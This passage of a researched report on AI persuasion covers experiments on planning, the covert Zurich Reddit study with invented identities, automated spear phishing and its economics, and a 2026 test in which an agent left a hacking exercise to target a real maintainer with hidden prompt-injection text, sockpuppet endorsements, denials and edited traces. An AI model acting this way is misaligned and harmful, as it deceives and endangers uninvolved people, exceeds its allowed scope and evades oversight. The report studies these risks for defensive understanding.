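The follow-up then replaced the bot with human targets. In one experiment, the targets played a role with assigned preferences and earned money for choosing in line with them. Human persuaders succeeded in 34% of games when these preferences were hidden and 35% when they were visible. This time o3 did better than the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when the preferences were visible. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment, where targets acted on their own opinions.

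o3 hardly ever persuaded a bot with hidden preferences, but it was good at persuading people. Moore and colleagues suggest that people volunteer information and respond to rhetoric that doesn't affect a strictly rational bot. Against the bot, o3 revealed about twice as many facts as people did, which is a losing strategy in that game, but the experiments on claim density suggest that revealing more facts may help persuade people.

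The role-play result is somewhat fragile. The researchers had to exclude 182 of the 413 games because the target hadn't made the right choice at the start, and only 78 of the remaining games involved o3. o3 also dates from April 2025, and later models may be better at finding out what someone wants.

There is some evidence that newer models can plan how to change other people's beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked six models to create beliefs in simulated characters without talking to them. For example, a model could make Anne believe that a clock is still in the kitchen by letting her see it there, sending her out and then moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform a group of 40 people. Every model, like the human group, was worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

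These characters only watched events, and the models could control everything the characters saw. The task is therefore closer to the version of MindGames with visible preferences, which o3 already played well, than to the version it failed.

### Planning against other models

The most direct comparison between persuaders with and without a plan comes from a small hackathon project, *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told AI assistants to steer simulated users towards bad choices in eight kinds of decision. Language models played both parts. Some assistants planned a strategy before the conversation, and others simply responded.

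Assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user openly, and the user refused. Assistants with a plan were more successful and less obviously manipulative. They often began by agreeing with the user, then emphasised the risks and offered an alternative. For example, when one user wanted to report unethical behaviour at work, the assistant praised his father's integrity, warned him that he might lose his career, and reassured him that he could still feed his dog if he took a gentler approach.

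Simulated users also accepted the assistant's recommendation more often in longer conversations, in 36% of scenarios with an extra turn and 15% without one. A detector that only had to classify assistants as manipulative or not missed 73% of the manipulative ones. But simulated users face no real consequences, such as losing a job, and the researchers had instructed the assistants to manipulate. The results therefore provide little evidence about how real people would respond or how often assistants would try to manipulate them without being told to.

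Persuading in steps also worked in Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim's *AREG*, a negotiation game in which models try to get money out of each other. Gradual persuasion did better than a single request, and asking for verification was a better defence than refusing outright. A model's skill at persuading was only weakly correlated with its skill at resisting (0.33).

Results for newer models vary a great deal with which model is trying to persuade which, and a stronger model evidently doesn't always persuade a weaker one. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 clearly influenced the smaller Gemma 4-31B in two settings but had the opposite effect in a third. In that third setting, Claude Opus 4.6 had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini.

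Being good at a task doesn't protect a model from bad advice about it either. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. Planning matters because one careless push can make a puzzle impossible. Without advice, the models solved 67% of the puzzles on average. Malicious advice lowered this by 20 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 18.

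The effect was larger in three more realistic tasks, which involved navigating websites, shopping online and deciding whether to accept changes to computer code. The average success rate was 71% without advice, 31% with malicious advice and 91% with helpful advice. Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash had similar success rates without advice, at 74% and 73%, but with malicious advice Gemini fell to 47% and DeepSeek to 25%. Despite their similar skill, the two models differed greatly in vigilance, the ability to tell good advice from bad.

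The models could usually identify a harmful suggestion when the researchers had them evaluate it separately, but they didn't make this check before following it. Adding a step that did so raised success under malicious advice by 36 percentage points, but lowered it by 17 points when the advice was good. An AI assistant meant to protect a resident from a persuasive agent may therefore accept misleading claims that it is able to detect, unless its developer makes it check them.

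### Whether planning has made AI more persuasive

There is very little evidence that planning has made AI agents better at persuading people. Cicero's planning made its messages better and probably won it many games, but Cicero was still less persuasive than human players. In MindGames, o3 persuaded people even though it failed at the kind of planning the game was meant to measure. Pi and colleagues found that a plan helped, but only against simulated users.

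The study of 19 models comes closest to testing planning directly on people. Choosing the best of several replies made open models modestly more persuasive and brought a smaller gain for commercial models. A planner that also anticipated the person's answers could gain more, but it could gain very little if most people respond to a long list of claims regardless of the order.

Planning would probably help most with someone like the former shopkeeper, who says little about what she wants and might turn against the closure if she heard every argument for it. Most participants in persuasion experiments are easier to talk to than she is. A good test would have the same model talk to two groups of people over several conversations, but let it plan ahead with only one group. It would also need some participants who don't volunteer their reasons. Even then, the test would cover only planning what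 to say, whereas the agent in the July 2026 test could also plan what to do with real tools.

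## The covert Reddit experiment with arguments fitted to each person

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike nearly everyone in the other experiments, didn't know they were taking part in research. The team posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For some comments, another model first guessed the person's age, politics and other traits so that the argument could be fitted to them. Many comments also included false claims about the writer's identity.

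### From a post to a reply

The researchers, who withheld their names, describe the system in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). It had six steps:

1. A model checked each new post and skipped those that called for knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
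4. Language models drafted 16 replies.
5. Another model compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. A semi-automated account published the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the drafts for both of these conditions. The third condition, called "community aligned", used a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had changed someone's mind on the forum. A researcher read every comment before it was posted.

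The system was a workflow rather than an agent, since the researchers had fixed its steps beforehand. It could look people up and write to them, but it rarely followed up. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, using an archive that the forum's moderators later released.

The false biographies appeared in the comments without a separate step for inventing a persona. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some comments in which the accounts claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the whole archive, and it flagged a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9% of comments. Some of these claims were less dramatic, such as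 one account's statement that it worked in tech.

### What a delta counts

When a reply changes the author's view, the author can award it a delta (Δ), the forum's own marker of a changed mind. The researchers used the share of comments that earned one as their measure of success:

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
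| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

The human baseline covers only direct replies to a post, which must challenge the author's view under the forum's rules. Any delta awarded in the discussion below a reply counts towards that reply, which is fairly generous to the humans. The "experts" were users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and had already earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The 98th percentile therefore means that the personalised comments succeeded more often, on average, than those of about 98% of these experienced users. The researchers thought this was close to a threshold that experts associate with existential risk from AI, which is a strong conclusion to draw from single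 comments to people who had asked for an argument.

The delta has some advantages over a rating in a paid survey. The posters chose the topic, held the opinion before any researcher was involved, and had no experimenter to please. But a delta doesn't show how far the opinion moved. In one of the draft's examples, a poster awards a delta just because a comment raised factors they had ignored. A delta also doesn't show whether the change lasted or affected what the poster did, and it misses anyone who read the discussion and changed their mind without saying so. And because people come to r/ChangeMyView to be challenged, the experiment shows little about whether an AI could get a reluctant stranger to listen.

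The comparison with humans is also less fair than it looks. An ordinary user may write only two lines, while the AI's comments had a median length of 226 words and were each chosen from 16 drafts. The comparison with experts partly addresses this difference. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) adds that some of the "human" comments may have been written with AI.

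The researchers' exclusion of deleted posts creates a larger uncertainty. They commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. If the three groups were about the same size, the 478 comments earned about 70 deltas. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the success rate over all 1,061 would be 70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, evidently including comments outside the main analysis. Both rates are still more than twice the human baseline, but the researchers don't explain whether they removed deleted posts from that baseline too.

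### False identities and no consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking this rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The secrecy also matched real manipulation, since a manipulator wouldn't disclose that an AI was writing.

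That is a reasonable argument for hiding the AI, but a poor one for inventing a rape survivor. People have good reason to give weight to what a survivor tells them about sexual violence, and a false survivor exploits that. This is manipulation, and it makes the results harder to interpret, because users may have awarded deltas for the invented experience rather than the argument. The two are hard to separate now because the experiment had no condition without false identities, and the archive doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment.

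The researchers also misled the AI. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instruction for guessing people's traits, in which the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. A model that would refuse to profile strangers without their consent may still do it if someone falsely claims they consented.

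The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it also defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, and according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they permanently stopped using the data. The Atlantic reported that one of them told a colleague the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

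Some of the harm was to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans there, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers write that no user ever voiced a suspicion that an AI was behind the comments, but a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the platform was able to identify most of the accounts.

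Researchers could have studied the question in other ways. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting to the forum. Researchers can also recruit people who agree to be in a study without telling them that an AI is involved, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2026. This gives up some realism, but all the participants know they are being studied.

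Since the researchers abandoned their data, outsiders can read the comments but can't recalculate the success rates by condition. The finding that AI comments often changed minds seems fairly safe, because the total number of deltas and later experiments with consenting participants both support it. The 98th percentile result is less certain because it depends on the discarded posts and on a comparison that nobody else can check. The contrast between personalised and generic comments is more reliable, because both kinds went through the same system and posts were randomly assigned to one or the other.

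### Two extra deltas

With about 160 posts in each group, the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is about two deltas. Chance alone could produce a much bigger gap, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +10 percentage points. The data therefore can't rule out a useful benefit from personal information, but they provide no real evidence of one.

The community-aligned comments did only about half as well as the others. Such training hadn't helped much in the study of 19 models either. But this condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two used three models, so the training may not be why it did worse.

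For a while, the best evidence that personal data helps came from a debate experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, randomly matched 900 Americans with a human or GPT-4 for a ten-minute written debate. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The results below show how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side, compared with a human who had no personal data:

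| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time. This is the study's best-known figure, and it comes from odds of 1.81 to 1 (1.81 ÷ 2.81 ≈ 64%). Humans who got the same data did no better than those without it, though they had no extra time to think about how to use it.

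None of this shows that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because that requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Its odds were 49% higher with the data (1.81 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 1.49), and the original paper reported this gain as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) acknowledged a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The correct interval for the gain runs from −3% to +128%, and if personal data made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. They now urge caution about attributing GPT-4's lead over humans to personalisation.

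### Why the studies disagree

That correction removes most of the conflict, but the estimate of 49% is still much larger than other studies would suggest. In the study of 19 models, information about the person added only 0.4 points. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no gain. Their 200-word messages from GPT-4 moved people by 4.8 points when fitted to the reader's demographic and political traits, and by 6.2 points when written for everyone. The difference could easily be chance. Using more traits didn't clearly help either.

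The most likely explanation is that the "generic" persuaders differed in how much they knew about the people they were trying to persuade. On r/ChangeMyView, every poster had written out their opinion and their reasons for it, so even the generic comments responded to one particular person's views, as a chatbot does in a long conversation. Salvi and colleagues assigned people a side at random, so what people wrote in the debate revealed less about their own views, and a few demographic facts may have helped make up for that.

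Message length may also affect how much personal data helps. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage of the debate, which makes the choice of argument matter more. They suspect the data influenced which issues GPT-4 raised, since its style didn't change. A persuader who can make 25 claims will probably include the right argument even without personal data. This is a guess, since no experiment has varied message length and personal data together, but newer evidence from very short messages fits it. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals of at most 280 characters and let them donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Appeals fitted to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity did better than generic ones in one of their two experiments.

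In the other experiment, Caffier and colleagues found a penalty for appeals fitted to the wrong kind of person. Similarly, Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages based on false traits moved people by only 3.1 points, half as much as generic ones. A bad profile can therefore be worse than none, and an agent that guesses traits from old posts will sometimes be wrong. If a correct guess adds 0.4 points and a wrong one loses 3.1, the agent has to be right at least 3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 0.4) ≈ 89% of the time to break even. However, the two numbers come from different experiments, and an agent in a conversation could notice its mistake and change course.

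Even a correct profile can mislead an agent. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what a demographic group believes, or treat its members as more alike than they are. An agent that knows the former shopkeeper on the Market Street committee is 61 and conservative might talk to her about taxes, when she cares about getting lorries in before nine.

Psychologists who favour personalisation object that age and party are the wrong data, and that personality and values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that demographic traits are the data real campaigns have, and that their study measured attitude change directly. Some of the favourable studies instead asked people how persuasive a message seemed. Researchers still disagree, and *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) cites large studies on both sides.

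Knowing a person's reasons for a belief may help an AI tailor its arguments more than knowing their demographics or personality. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Their belief fell substantially, even when the AI's replies were half as long or a single tailored message replaced the conversation. Larger falls were associated with factual argument rather than rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. The researchers conclude that the AI worked mainly by supplying relevant counterevidence, and an AI can judge what is relevant only if it knows why someone holds a belief.

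An agent could collect such reasons over time. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Personalising the chatbot, using either earlier conversations or a long survey, affected how people sought advice and shared information. The study didn't test persuasion on a fixed position, so it doesn't show whether an agent could use what people told it to influence them.

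The posters on r/ChangeMyView had already asked for replies, so the Zurich system could use personal data only to decide what to write. A fraudster who researches a target must first get that stranger to open the message.

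## Automated phishing by an agent that researches its targets

Phishing is fraud in which someone poses as a trustworthy sender to get people to open a link, reveal a password or send money. Most phishers send everyone the same text. Spear phishing emails are each written for one named person, which used to take a lot of work because someone had to research that person first. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, November 2024) reports an experiment in which AI did both the research and the writing. Unlike participants in a paid debate, the recipients could ignore the message.

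### From a name to an inbox

The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and told them to expect marketing emails. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work. For about half of them, an automated tool did the following:

1. GPT-4o searched the web for the person and usually read two to five sources.
2. It wrote a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues.
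3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email to suit the profile.
4. Software sent the email and recorded whether the person opened the link, which led to a harmless survey.

The model acted most like an agent during the search, because it kept looking until it had enough material. The other steps were fixed, as in the Reddit experiment. The models often refused requests that were openly for phishing, but never refused to research a person.

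The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In 8% the tool found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described somebody else. The emails did as follows:

| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, adapted from real spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true gap between the experts and the AI could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote just one email, about a research collaboration, and sent it to their whole group without researching anyone individually. It worked because everyone in the group had some connection to a university. The emails based on the AI's individual research did no better than this one, which relied only on that shared connection.

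A mistake may have helped the experts too. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link covered 25 extra words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, though chance could explain the difference.

### Larger and later tests

The largest test since then was less favourable to the AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their system started with only an email address and used small models that an attacker could run on private hardware. Its tailored emails got 10.0% of recipients to click, compared with 24.2% for a researcher with phishing expertise who spent seven minutes on each of 100 employees.

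Humans also did better in an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, which Czybik and colleagues summarise. The best human-written emails reached 79% and GPT-4's best reached 44%, so the tie in 2024 looks like the exception.

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, tailoring emails a little less than doubled the click rate among staff with public information online. Of these staff, 10.0% clicked on a tailored email, 6.0% on a generic one written by AI and 4.7% on a generic one written by a human. The study reports that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% for generic emails, but that comparison is less fair because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who seem to click less in general.

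More information about a target didn't make the emails more effective. Only 6.3% of the employees with the longest profiles clicked, compared with more than 12% of the rest. The small models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details, and people with a large public presence may also be more careful.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 American workers, showing them emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of information, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would say they'd click rose by 28%, so three extra levels roughly doubled the odds (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Details that matched a person's routine made an email more credible, while wrong or vague details made it look suspicious. However, the participants knew that the emails were fake, and people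 may act differently in a busy inbox.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, without researching the recipients individually. Twelve people (11%) clicked on at least one. That is close to the rate for generic spam in 2024, but the volunteers may have been cautious because they knew they were in a study of emails and received up to three within a few days.

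Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) have since studied phone scams. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, 4,100 American adults each judged a recording or transcript of a call rather than receiving a live one. According to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would do what an AI caller requested. That share rose to 36.1% for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress. People's judgments of how persuasive the caller was predicted their answers better than their judgments of whether it was human.

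None of this shows what the strongest current models can do by email, because the two email studies from 2026 used models that were more than a year old. In a small trial, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from the Berlin institute behind the study, says the university's staff had received security training and knew a test was coming. Real attacks could therefore succeed more often.

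### The cost of fooling one person

Even a mediocre email can pay if it is cheap enough. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2024 study, provide the figures for a calculation:

cost per person = hourly wage × hours spent + fixed costs

cost per theft = cost per person ÷ (click rate × share of clicks that lead to a theft)

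The analysis uses the average American wage of $34.55 an hour to value time, and counts 30 minutes for an email by hand and one minute for an automated one. Sending an email costs about one cent, and using the AI adds four cents. There are no good data on how many clicks lead to a theft, so the analysis uses a marketing figure, a median of 2.35% of clicks leading to a sale.

Targeting one person by hand costs 34.55 × 0.5 + 0.01 ≈ $17.29. Dividing by the click rate of 54.2% gives about $32 per click, and dividing that by 0.0235 gives $1,357 per theft. With automation, targeting one person costs 34.55 ÷ 60 + 0.05 ≈ $0.63, or $1.16 per click and $50 per theft.

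The average successful attack brings in $136, according to the industry estimate used in the paper. Someone working by hand would therefore lose more than $1,200 on each theft, and would do better researching only people with a lot of money or access. An automated attacker would make about $86 per theft. By these figures, automation brings the cost of each theft below what an ordinary victim loses, which makes tailored deception worthwhile against ordinary people.

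The result depends on the assumed theft rate and wages. If only 0.6% of clicks lead to a theft, the automated attack costs $194 per theft and loses money at American wages. At the average global wage of $2.25 an hour, even a manual attack costs only $89 per theft, so manual phishing was already profitable where labour is cheap. In the romance-fraud division that Gressel and colleagues mapped in Myanmar, 87% of the staff, many of them victims of trafficking, found people and won their trust. If AI did that work, fraudsters would have less reason to drop victims who have little money.

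An attacker also has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would take an engineer 260 hours, at a cost of $16,120. At the global wage, the automated attack makes about $1.63 per person contacted, so the attacker would need to contact about 9,900 people (16,120 ÷ 1.63) to recover that cost. That is half the town in the Market Street example, but a small fraction of a large city.

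The comparison is unfair to the human experts because it assumes half an hour of research and writing for each recipient, when their 54% came from a single email sent to 24 people. If that email took half an hour, it cost only about $0.73 per person, hardly more than the automated ones. The claim by Heiding and colleagues that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on counting half an hour for every recipient. Automation has a clearer advantage when the targets are too varied for one email to suit them all.

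The German study avoids this problem, because its human author wrote to each person separately. Here are both sets of figures, with the same wage and the same 2.35%:

| Method | Cost per person | Click rate | Cost per click | Cost per theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 2024 study | $17.29 | 54.2% | $31.89 | $1,357 |
| Automated, 2024 study | $0.63 | 53.8% | $1.16 | $50 |
| By hand, German study | $4.03 | 24.2% | $16.66 | $709 |
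| Automated, German study | $0.03 | 10.0% | $0.30 | $13 |

In the German study, the AI was less than half as persuasive as the human but more than 50 times cheaper per click. This is good evidence that agents can matter for safety without being more persuasive than people. But the cost per click might not stay this low, because people who receive many tailored emails would probably start to distrust them.

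Phone calls are much less profitable so far. The voice study estimates that human callers paid American wages lose $27 an hour, while the best AI voices earn $1 to $3 an hour. Recovering the cost of building the AI system would take at least 226 days of continuous calling.

### What a click leaves out

Opening a link takes little time or commitment, so people may click because they are curious or want to check whether an email is genuine, as well as because they believe it. In the German study, eleven employees who had clicked on tailored AI emails answered questions afterwards. Curiosity was the strongest motive they reported, and on average they leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong.

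For a theft to happen after the click, the victim still has to type in a password or approve a payment, and someone else may step in. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. If the marketing figure is right, 54 clicks would lead to about 1.3 thefts. The experiments stopped at the click, so the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

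Some studies have measured stronger outcomes than clicking a link. In the romance-fraud study, volunteers installed a harmless app, which requires more trust. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), automated callers tried to get sensitive information from participants, but the participants were playing a company's staff and had no secrets of their own to protect.

A click is also weaker evidence of persuasion than a changed belief. Someone who still favours closing Market Street a month after a conversation has probably been persuaded, whereas someone who clicks a link may only have found the email plausible for a moment. That is often long enough for a fraudster, so the fading that weakens political persuasion hardly matters if the victim sends money the same day.

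A fraudster also does not need most people to respond. One employee who clicks may be enough to let an attacker into an organisation's network, and at a click rate of 10%, writing to 20 employees gives about an 88% chance that at least one will click.

### Defences

AI can recognise many of these emails when asked to. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97.25%. It caught all 51 of the AI-written emails from the experiment, while GPT-4o caught 15%. In a smaller test, models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. Similarly, the puzzle-solving models did better when they had to check advice before following it.

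Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate emails would still make no mistakes on 18 of them about 40% of the time. If 1% of all email is phishing, as Heiding and colleagues assume, such a filter would flag about 50 legitimate emails in every 1,000 emails, along with the ten phishing emails, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can use the same models to revise an email until it passes.

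Ordinary filters did far worse. The German university's commercial system flagged one of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested it.

Training may help against generic phishing. Click rates at the university fell from 5–7% in two 2024 campaigns to about 4% for generic emails in the new study, though staff holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop. But one in ten employees still clicked on tailored emails, despite a warning shortly beforehand. Tailoring may also weaken the warnings colleagues give each other. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, as emails became more personal, people who didn't intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them.

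Trying to recognise AI callers is a poor defence. In the small study *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners distinguished AI voices from human ones in scam recordings only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants in the larger voice study recognised 70.3% of AI voices, but they also took most of the human callers for AI, so they were probably suspicious of everybody. Asking callers whether they are AI doesn't help much either, because models from the major vendors readily denied it when Gressel and colleagues tested them.

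The models' refusals protect people only if attackers have no alternative. Heiding and Lermen asked six models for scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing to help, while each of the other four complied with at least one kind of request 70% of the time or more. An attacker can also run an open model privately, as Czybik and colleagues did.

The German results suggest that putting less personal information online would help mainly if it left an attacker with nothing to use, since the employees with the most public information clicked least. Many universities and public bodies have to publish staff names and roles anyway.

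Czybik and colleagues put more trust in measures that limit the damage after someone clicks. If accounts require a second login step, a stolen password isn't enough to log in, and restricting what each account can access keeps one mistake from exposing the whole network. Heiding and Lermen also recommend digital identity systems that let recipients verify who sent a message. These measures don't depend on anyone noticing the deception, but the experiments didn't measure how much harm they would prevent.

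## The July 2026 test in which an agent invented people to press its case

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a real programmer to accept malicious code. Unlike in the phishing experiments, nobody had chosen the target or set up the AI to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agent searched the open internet for a way in, settled on a programmer who had no connection with the exercise, and invented other people to support its request.

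The programmer refused, so the incident is poor evidence of how persuasive agents are. It is better evidence of how likely they are to try persuasion, because no one had asked this agent to persuade anybody, whereas Akbulut and colleagues told their model to do so.

### A hacking exercise with few restrictions

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. An agent typically had to break into the network and find a protected piece of data. The institute counted 19 acts on the open internet that went beyond the exercise, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

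That is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that the institute hasn't established that the two models ran under the same conditions. Most of the acts also belong to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which included the attempt to win over a programmer. One run in 43 is about 2%, with a rough 95% interval from almost zero to 12%, so the original test can't show whether such attempts are rare or fairly common.

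Several features of the test made trouble more likely. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people. UK AISI said it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

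The mistake in the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

### How the agent tried to win over a maintainer

Programmers use the website GitHub to share code and propose changes to each other's projects. A project's maintainer decides which changes to accept, and accepting malicious code may spread it to everyone who installs the software. The agent therefore had more to gain from persuading one maintainer than from persuading many users.

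The agent found its target through two coincidences. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a project whose name matched one of the exercise's theme words. That led it to a second developer, whose email provider appeared in a record of internet addresses looked up inside the simulated network. The agent concluded that a machine in the exercise would install an update to this developer's software. No such machine existed, so even a successful attack would have harmed real users without bringing the agent closer to the data.

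The Hacker News reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. The agent researched both developers, confirmed that one of their email addresses was in use, and used the dates of earlier changes to estimate when its target would be online.

It then posted a bug report under an invented identity. In the visible text, it asked the maintainer to run a program, and in hidden text, it gave instructions to any AI coding assistant that might read the report for the maintainer. The agent also signed one report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to Thubron in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*.

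The agent's working notes contained a ranked list of next steps, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in edited form. If nobody responded to the bug report, the agent planned to offer a fix with malicious code hidden inside. It also considered mentioning the maintainer by name in a comment so that GitHub would email him. These notes are good evidence of planning in the strict sense, and they make intent easier to establish than it usually is for an AI system.

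The agent later offered the fix, and it also applied pressure in private. It sent the two developers five file transfers under made-up names. Two carried malicious files, and in the other three the agent tried to persuade a developer to accept the code.

When another GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. A second account, posing as a user of the software, wrote that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for the independent verification. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent later claimed to have corrected an accidental mistake while adding a new version of the malicious code. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

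### What a false endorsement can do

An invented reviewer can be effective because people treat separate endorsements as independent evidence. Suppose a maintainer puts the odds that a stranger's code is safe at 4 to 1, and thinks an honest reviewer is three times as likely to approve safe code as malicious code. An honest reviewer's approval should raise the odds to 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, and the maintainer's confidence from 80% to about 92%. But a reviewer controlled by the code's author would approve it whether or not it was safe, so that approval should leave the odds at 4 to 1.

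A false approval would have less influence on a popular project, where there are dozens of real opinions, than on a small one, where it might be the only opinion the maintainer has. Similarly, three letters from invented parents could easily outnumber the real letters the Market Street committee receives about the closure.

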